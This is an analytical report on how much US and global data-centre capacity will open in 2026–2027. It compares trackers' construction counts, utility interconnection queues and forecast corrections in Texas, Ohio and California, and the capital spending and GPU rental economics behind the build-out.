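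These revisions show that the news of delays did not surprise the firm, but they don't show that its forecast was right, because a forecaster who ignored the news would have revised just as little. Errors at individual sites can also cancel out in a total. The forecast was for December, so in June there was no outcome to compare it with. The article also says SemiAnalysis "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. In June, this meant only that the prediction matched the company's own guidance, which could turn out to be wrong.

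SemiAnalysis has a record of spotting delays early. It warned clients that buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, were behind schedule before CoreWeave, the tenant, reported its third-quarter results in 2025. But SemiAnalysis chose the examples in the article, and a fair test would include every site in the database.

Both firms benefit commercially from the argument. Sightline's customers include utilities such as Southern Company and NextEra, and its data are worth more to them if announcements are unreliable. SemiAnalysis sells to technology companies and investors, and gains if cheaper trackers seem untrustworthy. SemiAnalysis blames "vibe-coded" forecasts, made by having AI tools compile press releases with little checking. Sightline uses AI to gather data, which its analysts then review, but SemiAnalysis also uses AI agents to search thousands of government websites.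 The firms differ in how carefully they check the results, and neither has published its full list of sites for others to compare.

### Reading a site from above

Satellite images are most useful for checking outdoor construction. A data centre needs chillers, the large cooling machines that often stand on the roof. Each chiller can remove a limited amount of heat, so counting them gives a rough maximum for the computing equipment a building can run.

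Knuhtsen and colleagues used this method on a planned 300 MW campus in New Jersey that the developer DataOne is building for Nebius.

| Date | DataOne's public schedule or claim | What SemiAnalysis saw or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by the end of the year | – |
| June 2025 | First delivery moves to August | – |
| September 2025 | 50 MW building about to be delivered | Chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof |
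| October 2025 | – | First 25 MW delivered |
| 15 December 2025 | – | Second set of chillers still being installed |
| January or February 2026 | – | Full 50 MW complete |

The shell of the building went up very fast, so a picture of the walls alone would have made the project look closer to completion than it was. The missing chillers showed that the developer's September claim was too optimistic, but not whether the electrical equipment inside worked, whether Nebius had installed its servers, or exactly when the first 25 MW began running. SemiAnalysis saw in its December image that the chillers were missing, but it inferred the delivery in October 2025 and the completion in early 2026.

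This site also shows how much the choice of measure matters. At the end of 2025, it had about a quarter of the 100 MW promised. One tracker could count that as one late project, another as about 75 MW of late capacity, and a third could record a building that took 10–11 months to build, faster than the industry norm of 12–18 months.

Some delays are visible only in documents. The developer STACK Infrastructure is building a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle plans to use, and the project's public schedule had operations starting in late 2026. The campus was to generate its own power in two gas plants. Under air-pollution rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces a stricter review as a major source. The permit applications proposed limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and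 in March 2026 they postponed their decision until July and ordered a public hearing.

Oracle withdrew the applications in April and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells would still need gas from a new pipeline, which the state had refused to let cross its land. On 15 May, the federal energy regulator began a full review of the route. In June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029.

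The filings are strong evidence that gas would not arrive in August 2026, the date in the pipeline contract. They are weaker evidence for a 2029 opening, which depends on how long the review and construction take and on Oracle finding no other source of power. The case also complicates SemiAnalysis's argument, since this was a well-funded project with a customer, not a speculative announcement. SemiAnalysis had already expected the site to open in 2027, so moving the opening to 2029 did not affect the forecast for the end of 2026.

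SynMax, another firm that sells satellite data, estimates completion dates by comparing a site's progress in images with benchmarks for how long each stage of construction takes. Vantage, the developer of a 1.4 GW complex in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle and OpenAI are due to use, said the first building would be ready in the second half of 2026. According to Index.vn, images from early April showed clear development at only one of six building sites, and SynMax estimated that the first building would not be ready before December 2027. Such benchmarks come from past projects, so they could overestimate construction time for a developer that uses many prefabricated parts, as DataOne did.

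### What counts as under construction

Published totals for data centres under construction range from 5 GW to more than 66 GW. In February, the same month as Sightline's estimate, GlobeSt (2026) reported that the property firm JLL had counted more than 35 GW in North America alone. By mid-2026 JLL's count was over 66 GW, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge* (2026). Another property firm, CBRE, gives 7.5 GW for mid-2026 in *North America Data Center Trends H1 2026* (2026), but that figure covers only eight established markets. BNEF, the energy research firm that forecast 118 GW for 2030, counts 15.9 GW in the United States.

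| Count | Under construction | Where | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | 5 GW | Worldwide, large projects only | 2026 |
| Jefferies, June 2026 | 12 GW | United States | 2026 |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | 7.5 GW | Eight North American markets | Any |
| BNEF | 15.9 GW | United States | Any |
| JLL, early 2026 | More than 35 GW | North America | Any |
| JLL, mid-2026 | More than 66 GW | North America | Any |

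Most of the sevenfold gap between Sightline's and JLL's totals in February probably comes from opening dates, since much of what JLL counted will open in 2027 or later. CBRE's total is low because 77% of the construction JLL counts is in newer markets. The gap between BNEF and JLL is harder to explain, but they may count campuses differently. When a developer starts one of six buildings, one researcher may count only that building and another the whole site.

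Estimates differ even on how much data-centre capacity opened in 2025. Sightline puts it at nearly 6 GW and Jefferies at 8.9 GW, according to BTW Media. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) says he gave up on an article because he could not find out how many data centres the United States had built in 2025. Federal regulators have no category for data centres, and researchers have to decide whether, for example, two NTT buildings in Virginia with a restaurant between them are one site or two. A person who negotiates data-centre deals for a large technology company told him that firms treat some of the necessary information as trade secrets.

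Better coverage can also raise a tracker's count without any new construction. Construction Dive (2026) reports that the number of operating US projects in Cleanview's data rose by 124% between March and August 2026, while planned projects rose by 203%. The US can't have more than doubled its working data centres in five months, so Cleanview must have added many that already existed.

Similar revisions may have undone one of the bears' arguments. In March, Munis (2026) reported that developers had added 25 GW to the US pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, according to Wood Mackenzie. Pessimists took this as a sign that the boom was slowing. But Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) later put additions in the first quarter of 2026 at 36 GW, "down 19%" from the previous quarter:

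36 GW ÷ 0.81 ≈ 44 GW

Unless the firm changed its definition, it raised its figure for late 2025 from 25 GW to about 44 GW. The fall from the previous quarter's roughly 50 GW would then be about 11%, not 50%, although the firm may have raised that quarter's figure too.

### Late, not started or never built

Several other firms have estimated how much of the pipeline will fail, but their percentages describe different outcomes. The research firm Bernstein considers about 35% of planned US data centres feasible, according to *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026), which applies the figure to the number of facilities. *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) appears to describe the same estimate but applies it to capacity. The difference could be large, because a few enormous campuses make up much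 of the announced capacity and may be the hardest to build. EconoTimes also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule.

SynMax estimates from satellite data that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 will be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The firm also found that 60% of projects due in 2027 had not started. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that four companies told the Financial Times their projects were on track. Wood Mackenzie found that a third of 241 GW of disclosed capacity was under active development, according to Zitron, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026).

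| Estimate | Share | Of what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 30–50% | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | Not open by the end of the year |
| SynMax | About 40% | US projects due in 2026 | More than three months late |
| Jefferies | 50% | 24 GW due in the US in 2026 | Not under construction in June |
| SynMax | 60% | Projects due in 2027 | Not started |
| Jefferies | Up to 80% | US capacity due in 2027 and 2028 | Not substantially started |
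| Goldman Sachs | About half | Capacity planned for the next few years | Not ready on schedule |
| Wood Mackenzie | 67% | 241 GW of disclosed capacity | Not under active development |
| Currence | About half | All announced US capacity | Never built |
| Bernstein | About 65% | All announced US capacity | Not feasible |

The most worrying figures for 2027 and 2028 partly reflect when SynMax's images were taken, around April 2026. That left 20 months until the end of 2027, so a project that had not started could still finish on time if building took 12–18 months. The 50% figure for 2026 is more serious, because a project that had not started by June had almost no chance of opening that year.

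Cancellations are much rarer than you would expect from any of these percentages, but they are rising. Christian reported in late October that the data firm RegLayer had counted 47 large US projects that fell through in 2026. That would be 6% of the 777 projects in Sightline's database, though the two firms use different lists.

A count of cancelled sites can overstate or understate the capacity lost. It overstates the loss when developers withdraw a proposal before a public vote and move it to a friendlier county, as Knuhtsen and colleagues describe, and understates it when developers drop sites quietly. Wang considers local opposition "a true material driver" of failed projects, citing a $1 billion proposal in Michigan that its developers withdrew in December 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that opposition mostly stops projects that existed only on paper. Maine came close to a statewide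 ban on new data centres, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there.

### What the count for 2026 could settle

By early December 2026, researchers had only partial figures for the year's openings. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) reports that Austin and San Antonio alone completed 1.7 GW in the first half, over a quarter of what Sightline counted worldwide in all of 2025. The report's record of 25 GW "absorbed" across North America measures the space that tenants took up, not the capacity that opened, and many of those tenants were signing for buildings due in 2028.

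| Result for 2026 | What it would support |
|---|---|
| 8–11 GW of the 16 GW on Sightline's list opens | Sightline's estimate of delays |
| More than 11 GW of it opens | Neither firm, since SemiAnalysis also expected the unstarted projects to miss the year |
| The United States adds far more than 12 GW | SemiAnalysis's claim that the list left out much real construction |
| North American capacity ends the year within a few per cent of SemiAnalysis's June forecast | SemiAnalysis's claim that it had already allowed for delays |
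| Many sites with permits, power and tenants open late | Sightline's warning that shortages affect serious projects too |

Several of these could happen together. Suppose the world adds 20 GW, including 9 GW from Sightline's list. Sightline would be right that 44% of the capacity it tracked was late, and SemiAnalysis would be right that the list covered less than half of what opened. Outsiders could check this only if Sightline published its list and SemiAnalysis published its June forecast, but the firms sell both.

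### The dispute over 2027

In October 2026, Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, showed SemiAnalysis's forecast that the world would add 43 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027 on the All-In podcast. He called it too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW, based on what he described as a hunch. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) replied in *Datacenters 2027* with a headline figure of 50 GW, roughly the total built worldwide up to 2024.

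Their main evidence is a set of images of 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction, with more than 24 GW due in 2027. Most are over halfway done, and the cooling and electrical equipment outside the buildings is already in place. If all of them open on time, they will almost reach Gerstner's total. If 26% of their capacity slips, as Sightline found for 2025, they will supply about 18 GW, and other sites worldwide would need to add only 7 GW to reach 25 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that hundreds of other sites are also well advanced, so on this evidence 25 GW looks too low.

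The images provide less support for the 50 GW figure, because another 26 GW has to come from elsewhere even if all 40 campuses open on time. For that remainder, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues rely on their counts of construction starts and on leases that tenants can't cancel, worth slightly under $1 trillion so far in 2026. Data centres with such leases can still be finished late.

A rough check is possible from the 60 GW that SemiAnalysis counts as under construction. If projects start and finish at a steady rate:

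capacity opening per year ≈ capacity under construction ÷ average building time in years

To open 50 GW a year from a stock of 60 GW, developers would have to finish projects in about 14 months on average. They would have about 17 months to open 43 GW a year, and about 29 months to open 25 GW. Projects usually take 12–18 months, which supports SemiAnalysis's forecast. But that range may be too short for campuses of a gigawatt or more, and starts have been accelerating, so many of the projects in the 60 GW began recently. If projects took two years on average, the same stock would yield 30 GW a year.

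The two sides may also end up counting different things. SemiAnalysis expects that chips, including memory, could replace buildings and power as the main shortage in 2027 and 2028. Developers could then deliver more than 40 GW of data centres with much less of that capacity running AI chips, and Gerstner's 25 GW might be close to the working capacity. Delays in 2026 would also make SemiAnalysis's forecast more likely to prove right, because capacity delayed past December would count towards the 2027 total.

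## Why do requests for grid power overstate demand?

Utilities have to plan power lines and plants years before satellites can photograph any construction. Their earliest sign of a new data centre is usually a request for a connection. These requests form a queue, which utilities use to help forecast demand.

### How a queue becomes a forecast

*Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a study for the non-profit Energy Systems Integration Group, reviewed more than two dozen such forecasts. A project typically starts with an informal inquiry, followed by a formal request that leads to engineering studies. Later the developer signs a letter authorising the utility to design and build the connection, and then a service agreement that sets the terms of supply. Utilities give more weight to projects that are further along, but some count only signed contracts, while others add a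 share of the earlier requests.

Many early requests come to nothing, but developers usually wait to hear what a connection will cost and when it will be ready before they sign, according to London Economics International. A utility that counts every request may therefore overestimate demand, while one that counts only signed agreements may start building too late.

California publishes the weights it uses. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) starts with 23,278 MW of requests and makes two cuts:

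expected peak = requested capacity × 67% × confidence level

At its peak, a finished data centre is expected to draw 67% of its requested capacity. The confidence level is the share of projects at each stage that the Commission expects developers to build.

| Stage | Requested | Confidence, planning forecast | Confidence, high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 MW | 70% | 100% |
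| Active application | 9,587 MW | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 MW | 0% | 10% |
| **Expected new peak demand by 2040** | | **4,855 MW** | **7,381 MW** |

Active applications, for example, contribute 9,587 × 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 2,120 MW to the planning forecast. The Commission makes an exception for Silicon Valley Power, where it sets confidence at 100% for every stage because new projects quickly replace any that withdraw. The planning forecast is 21% of the requested capacity, and the high forecast is 32%. Planners use the high forecast for local lines, which have to cope if more projects go ahead than expected.

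### One project, three requests

A developer can often finish a data centre before a utility can finish the lines and power plants to supply it. It therefore makes sense to apply to several utilities and build wherever power comes first, which Xie and colleagues call rational risk management. Applying is also cheap, and a former Texas utility commissioner, quoted by London Economics, said developers will "buy queue positions all day long" as long as that remains true.

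Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to three utilities for power. It builds in one utility's territory, and the site's demand peaks at half the power it requested from that utility.

| | Utility A | Utility B | Utility C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Forecast if each utility counts half | 250 MW | 250 MW | 250 MW | 750 MW |
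| Forecast if each counts a sixth | 83 MW | 83 MW | 83 MW | 250 MW |
| Actual peak demand | 250 MW | 0 | 0 | 250 MW |

The requests add up to six times the actual demand. If each utility counts a sixth of its request, the total is right, but utility A has planned for only a third of what it needs, and the others have planned for demand that never appears. The utilities also can't easily know that a sixth is the right share, because developers rarely tell them about their alternative sites.

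Developers request more power than they will use partly because they apply before their plans are complete. Wilson and Meyer explain that a landlord with several tenants may request the most power they could all need, sometimes before knowing who the tenants will be.

London Economics cites a former Google engineering director's estimate that there are five to ten times as many requests as data centres being built. Power plant developers have been applying to several queues at once for longer than data-centre developers have, and Xie and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the plants in those queues have historically reached operation.

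Public-interest groups said in a 2025 federal case that PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had no way to check whether a project proposed in one utility's territory had also been proposed in another's. *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, from RMI, a non-profit that promotes clean energy, describes the stricter screening PJM introduced for its 2026 forecast. Projects due within three years must show a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a commitment to build. PJM discounts later projects unless they have reached milestones such as control of the site. A developer could still control two sites and build on only one, but keeping both in the forecast now costs more.

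### The size of the queues

LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles the Texas grid operator's documents, puts requests in spring 2026 at about 410 GW. The record peak demand for the whole Texas grid is 85.5 GW. The individual peaks of the large loads already running added up to 3.9 GW, equal to 0.9% of the requests. Most of the projects were not due to open yet, so the 0.9% isn't a success rate.

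Texas law makes it hard for ERCOT to leave out weak requests. A 2023 law required state regulators to consider load for which a utility has no signed agreement, according to *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), a presentation by ERCOT executives to its board. ERCOT's rules now treat a letter from a utility officer as sufficient evidence. Within a year, the data-centre growth that utilities reported for 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78 GW, mostly because of such letters.

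The forecast built from these submissions put the 2025 peak at 94 GW. Click2Houston's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* (2026) reports that the record from August 2023 still stood in April 2026, so within months the forecast had proved at least 10% too high. Weather may explain part of the error. The next edition projected that demand would reach 367.8 GW in 2032, more than four times the record.

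RMI found that Georgia Power's pipeline of large customers could add more than 68 GW by 2032, about four times the highest demand the utility has ever served. In May 2026, more than 60 GW of that was still in early technical review, with no binding contract or financial commitment. Before 2021, the company connected about 100 MW of large projects a year. London Economics notes that even Microsoft, a major customer, asked Georgia's regulator in 2024 to base near-term decisions mainly on mature projects with firm commitments.

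### What happened when applicants had to pay

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data-centre connections in March 2023. Requests continued to accumulate until 50 customers had asked for 30 GW, nearly three times the utility's usual peak of 10.5 GW. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to create a tariff for data centres. Applicants then had 45 days to request a study and pay an estimated $10,000–100,000 for it, according to the law firm Vorys. Those who proceeded had to sign contracts with minimum monthly bills and exit fees.

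Published accounts of what remained range from 5.6 GW to 17.8 GW, because they describe different stages.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 30 GW | Requests before the tariff |
| 13 GW | Requests whose developers would pay for a study |
| 5.6 GW | New contracts signed under the tariff |
| 17.8 GW | The 5.6 GW plus 12.2 GW already under contract, due to open by 2035 |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, while E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* gives the fall as 30 GW to 5.6 GW. The figures differ because fewer developers signed once they had seen the service plans and financial terms, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). RMI's figure of 17.8 GW includes older contracts that were not part of the 30 GW, so dividing it by 30 GW would overstate the share of requests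 that survived, at 59%. Contracts were signed for 5.6 GW of the 30 GW, or 19%.

The fall to 13 GW is strong evidence of speculation. A large data centre costs billions of dollars, yet developers let 17 GW of requests lapse rather than pay a fee of $100,000. Some may instead have found other sites while they waited.

The fall from 13 GW to 5.6 GW is harder to interpret. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that 12-year contracts and steep exit penalties drive away customers the state should want. If those customers built elsewhere, Ohio's forecast fell without any drop in national demand. Nobody appears to have checked whether the lost projects were built elsewhere.

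Demand forecasts fell by less than the queue of requests. RMI reports that forecast demand for 2030 dropped by about a third at AEP Ohio, to 7.6 GW, and by about half at Indiana Michigan Power, to 3.2 GW. These figures presumably cover only large customers, since each is below the utility's historic peak demand. Indiana's 2025 settlement required long-term financial commitments and the regulator's approval before a customer could reduce its contracted capacity.

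AEP Ohio's earlier forecast works out to about 11.4 GW, 50% above the new one. Requests had been more than five times what developers signed for, so the utility had evidently already discounted them. Its parent company, AEP, described such a method to PJM. AEP started with roughly 35 GW of requests in Ohio, kept only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and counted 60% of their demand, the minimum then set by the tariffs in Ohio and Indiana.

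### ERCOT's back-test

ERCOT has compared requests with what customers actually did. Its finding that new data centres peaked at 49.8% of the power they had requested was one of three results that Vegas and colleagues reported to the board in April 2025. The other two concerned timing:

- New large loads due between 2022 and 2024 entered service about 220 days late on average.

- Of the load backed by officers' letters and due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

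ERCOT turned these results into corrections. It moved opening dates back by 180 days, cut every new data centre to 49.8% of its request, and cut anything that relied on a letter to 55.4%. A 100 MW data centre backed only by a letter therefore counts as:

100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 ≈ 27.6 MW

About 55 GW of the 78 GW of data-centre growth reported for 2030 relied on letters. Ignoring the delay, the corrections leave:

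(55 GW × 0.276) + (23 GW × 0.498) ≈ 27 GW

That is 34% of the data-centre requests. RMI gives 37% for all requested load, which is plausible because the 49.8% cut does not apply to factories and other customers.

ERCOT's corrections vary with the forecast's purpose. For transmission planning, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) dropped the delay and restored contracted projects to their full size. For its budget, ERCOT assumed a one-year delay and counted only 20% of the energy use of projects with letters.

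| Forecast | 100 MW data centre with a contract | 100 MW data centre with only a letter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' submissions | 100 MW | 100 MW | None |
| Adjusted forecast, April 2025 | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW | 180 days |
| Transmission planning, June 2025 | 100 MW | 27.6 MW | None |
| ERCOT's budget (energy, as equivalent MW) | 49.8 MW | 10 MW | 365 days |

ERCOT's budget needs a low demand estimate because overestimating demand would leave it short of fee revenue. Transmission planners worry more about building a line that is too small than one that is too large.

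### Will the corrections hold for gigawatt sites?

The corrections may be too large, because the 55.4% probably includes projects that were just late. A project 220 days behind schedule would have been running by February 2025 only if it was due before about July 2024. If due dates fell evenly through 2024, this delay alone would have left about half of the load in service, close to what ERCOT found. Many of the missing projects could have opened later in 2025, and by 2030 the delay would hardly matter. Without the 55.4% cut, the data-centre figure for 2030 would be 39 GW instead of 27 GW.

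The 49.8% could also rise as the sites fill up. Wilson and Meyer report that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, assumes data centres add 20% of their eventual load each year. On that schedule, a site would use 40% of its requested power in its second year even if it later used all of it. But Silicon Valley Power, which has long served data centres, has seen them use at most 67% of the power they requested. That suggests many established sites always leave at least a third of their requested power unused.

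None of this evidence comes from gigawatt AI campuses, which Wilson and Meyer call unprecedented and which make up a large part of the queue. ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) lists 137 new requests totalling about 140 GW, averaging roughly 1 GW each. Companies with chips waiting in warehouses have good reason to use all the power they can get, which would raise the share of requested power that they draw. But a larger campus takes longer to fill and gives its owner more chances to cancel a phase, which would lower it. If Texas data centres drew 67% of their requests instead of 49.8%, with the other cut unchanged, the 27 GW would become 36 GW.

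An average is also less useful when a few projects dominate. With a hundred 20 MW sites, the share that gets built should be close to the average. A utility expecting two 1 GW campuses may get both, one or neither, and planning for 49.8% of each could be badly wrong in all three cases.

In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT offered regulators an updated success rate, based on computing sites due by March 2026, but recommended using Batch Zero instead. This process studies many large projects together and allocates grid capacity among them. ERCOT expected it to give a firmer starting point because projects must meet set criteria to take part. Webb's *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (2026) reported that regulators approved the process in June but reduced the non-refundable fees. This made speculative applications cheaper than they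 would have been under ERCOT's plan. In August, ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) warned that checking which projects qualified would delay the forecast. The study results are due in April 2027.

### How large is the national overstatement?

Wilson and Meyer found that US utilities' forecasts, added together, had peak demand growing by 166 GW by 2030, compared with 24 GW in the forecasts of three years earlier. Data centres account for about 55% of the growth, or 91 GW. According to RMI, the consultancy Grid Strategies, where Wilson and Meyer both work, estimates that utilities may overstate data-centre growth by 25 GW. Actual growth would then be about 66 GW, and the utilities' figure would be 38% too high. This error is far smaller than the excess in the queues because most utilities discount requests before forecasting.

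Later forecasts differ too much to show whether 66 GW or 91 GW is more accurate. BloombergNEF's base case adds 71 GW of capacity between the end of 2025 and 2030, while Bank of America expects about 125 GW of new load over five years. Because capacity can exceed peak demand, BloombergNEF's 71 GW might add less than that to the grid's peak load.

London Economics judged the forecasts more harshly after comparing them with chip supply, but the estimate of chip production it used was probably far too low. Its evidence on duplicate requests is much stronger and doesn't depend on chip supply.

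Queues can also miss data centres. The American Public Power Association notes that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, predicts that on-site generation will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, but it gives a plausible reason for the shift. A utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later say it can't deliver before 2029, often without paying a penalty. Utilities may therefore have caused some of the 220-day delay in Texas.

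Under Batch Zero, a 1,000 MW data centre with its own power plant can agree never to take more than 100 MW from the grid. A forecaster who reads that limit as the size of the site would miss 900 MW. Most sites with their own generation plan to join the grid eventually, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so many are probably in a connection queue already. Meta's Ohio campus, by contrast, is designed never to connect to PJM's grid. Forecasters have to use air permits and orders for generating equipment to count such sites.

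## Can spending and revenue show whether the build-out will pay?

A developer can request grid power at little cost, so capital spending is better evidence that a company intends to build. Analysts can also use spending figures to compare the cost of the build-out with what customers pay for AI, although the comparison depends on how long chips last and who collects the revenue.

### Spending and its forecasts

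The five hyperscalers' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the spending plans of the four largest.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
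| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total rose about 14% in nine months. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

Longer-term forecasts appear to have missed by more. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that meeting the hyperscalers' extra computing needs would take about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. That left less than $1.45 trillion for the hyperscalers to fund themselves over four years, but their capital spending should exceed $1.2 trillion in the first two. The comparison is rough, because they borrow some of that money and spend some of it on things other than AI, but they are well ahead of the forecast.

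Long-range forecasts have also risen. The blogger Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that the industry's estimates in late 2024 ran from $1 trillion to $9 trillion over a decade. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a 200 GW build-out in the United States would cost $8.2 trillion. By September his estimate for 2025–2032 was $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP a year. The later figure includes early work on projects that developers will finish after 2032, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

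Even forecasts from one firm can be hard to reconcile. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner projected that annual AI capital spending would approach $2 trillion by 2030. A month later, it forecast that AI infrastructure spending would pass $2 trillion in 2027 (Shepherd, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*). The second forecast probably covers more kinds of spending.

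Capital spending measures what builders believe about demand, though bulls often cite its rise as proof of demand. A company that starts a data centre today is betting on customers it hopes to have in two years. It may also build because it fears losing ground to a rival. If five companies each build enough to serve 30% of the market, together they build 50% too much, even though each plan looks reasonable by itself.

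Spending also changes for reasons unrelated to demand. Shepherd reports that higher memory prices will make AI servers more expensive, so buyers will pay more for the same computing. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. An analyst who used spending to measure demand would have mistaken that cut for a fall in demand.

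### What a gigawatt costs each year

In his September paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200 MW AI campus costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At that rate, a gigawatt of capacity would cost $41 billion, including $28 billion for computing equipment.

Owners spread these costs over the years they expect to use the assets. If the building and power infrastructure last 20 years:

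annual cost = ($28 billion ÷ equipment life) + ($13 billion ÷ 20)

The result is about $6 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, and nearly $10 billion if it lasts three. Neither figure includes power, staff or profit.

A fixed annual payment that also gives investors a return r over n years is:

annual payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table below uses a 12% return. Its last column adds about $0.5 billion a year for electricity, assuming the site draws a full gigawatt at $60 per megawatt-hour, and divides the total among the roughly 421,000 GPUs that five of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses would hold. It also assumes that every GPU is rented around the clock.

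| Equipment life | Annual cost, no return | Annual cost with a 12% return | Rent needed per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10.0 billion | $13.4 billion | $3.77 |
| 4 years | $7.7 billion | $11.0 billion | $3.11 |
| 5 years | $6.3 billion | $9.5 billion | $2.72 |
| 6 years | $5.3 billion | $8.6 billion | $2.46 |

In October 2026, a B200 GPU rented on demand for $6.01 an hour. At that price the gigawatt data centre would earn about $22 billion a year, enough to pay for itself even if it lasted only three years. But on-demand rentals are a small part of the market, the price reflects a shortage, and few owners can rent out every GPU every hour. If customers rented the GPUs 70% of the time, the owner could earn 12% over five years as long as rents fell by no more than about 25% a year. Staff and other costs would lower that limit. Analysts can therefore agree that a gigawatt is profitable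 at today's rents but disagree about whether those rents will last.

Estimates of construction cost per gigawatt also vary. The consultancy Bain projects $5–6.5 trillion of spending on nearly 150 GW of new capacity, or $33–43 billion per gigawatt. Parekh reports that the neocloud Nebius needs roughly $250 billion for 5 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at $60–80 billion per gigawatt.

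Some of the gap depends on how much of a site holds AI chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft reached $41 billion per gigawatt by assuming that 70% of capacity held GPU equipment, at $40 million per megawatt. Filling the whole site with GPU equipment would raise the total to $53 billion. Huang, whose company sells the chips, may also be pricing newer and more expensive ones. If a gigawatt costs $70 billion and all of the extra money goes on equipment, the annual cost, with equipment spread over five years, nearly doubles from $6.3 billion to $12 billion.

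### How long do the chips last?

Companies choose how many years they assume equipment will last in their accounts. A longer life doesn't change the cash spent, but it raises reported profit by spreading the cost over more years. Suppose two-thirds of the four companies' spending in 2026, or about $490 billion, goes on computing equipment. Writing it off over five years costs $97 billion a year, while writing it off over three costs $162 billion a year. For one year's purchases, the choice changes annual profit by about $65 billion.

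Bears argue that a chip loses most of its value when a much better one appears, long before it breaks. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that data centres financed over long periods could have shorter useful lives than their owners expect. Bulls point to Nvidia's A100, which still earned a respectable rent in 2026, six years after its launch.

A chip can stay in use without repaying its cost. In the example above, electricity costs about 14 cents per GPU-hour. An owner with spare power would keep renting out an old chip at 50 cents an hour, because turning it off would earn nothing. But a new GPU must earn an average of about $2.72 an hour over five years to repay its cost. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that old chips were good investments. Their lifetime rental income would be much better evidence.

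A shortage of power can shorten or lengthen a chip's useful life. Keeping an old chip running means giving up the rent that a newer, more efficient one could earn with the same electricity, so owners may replace it early. But if delays keep new chips out of service, customers have to rent old chips, which raises the old chips' value.

Analysts who expect strong demand will therefore tend to predict longer lives than those who expect a glut, so the predicted life is not independent evidence about demand.

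### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

Gartner (2026) estimated in October that the owners of AI data centres would have to take in $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to cover the investment already announced and its financing costs and earn a 12% return. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects them to take in no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Gartner warns that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they keep spending at their current pace.

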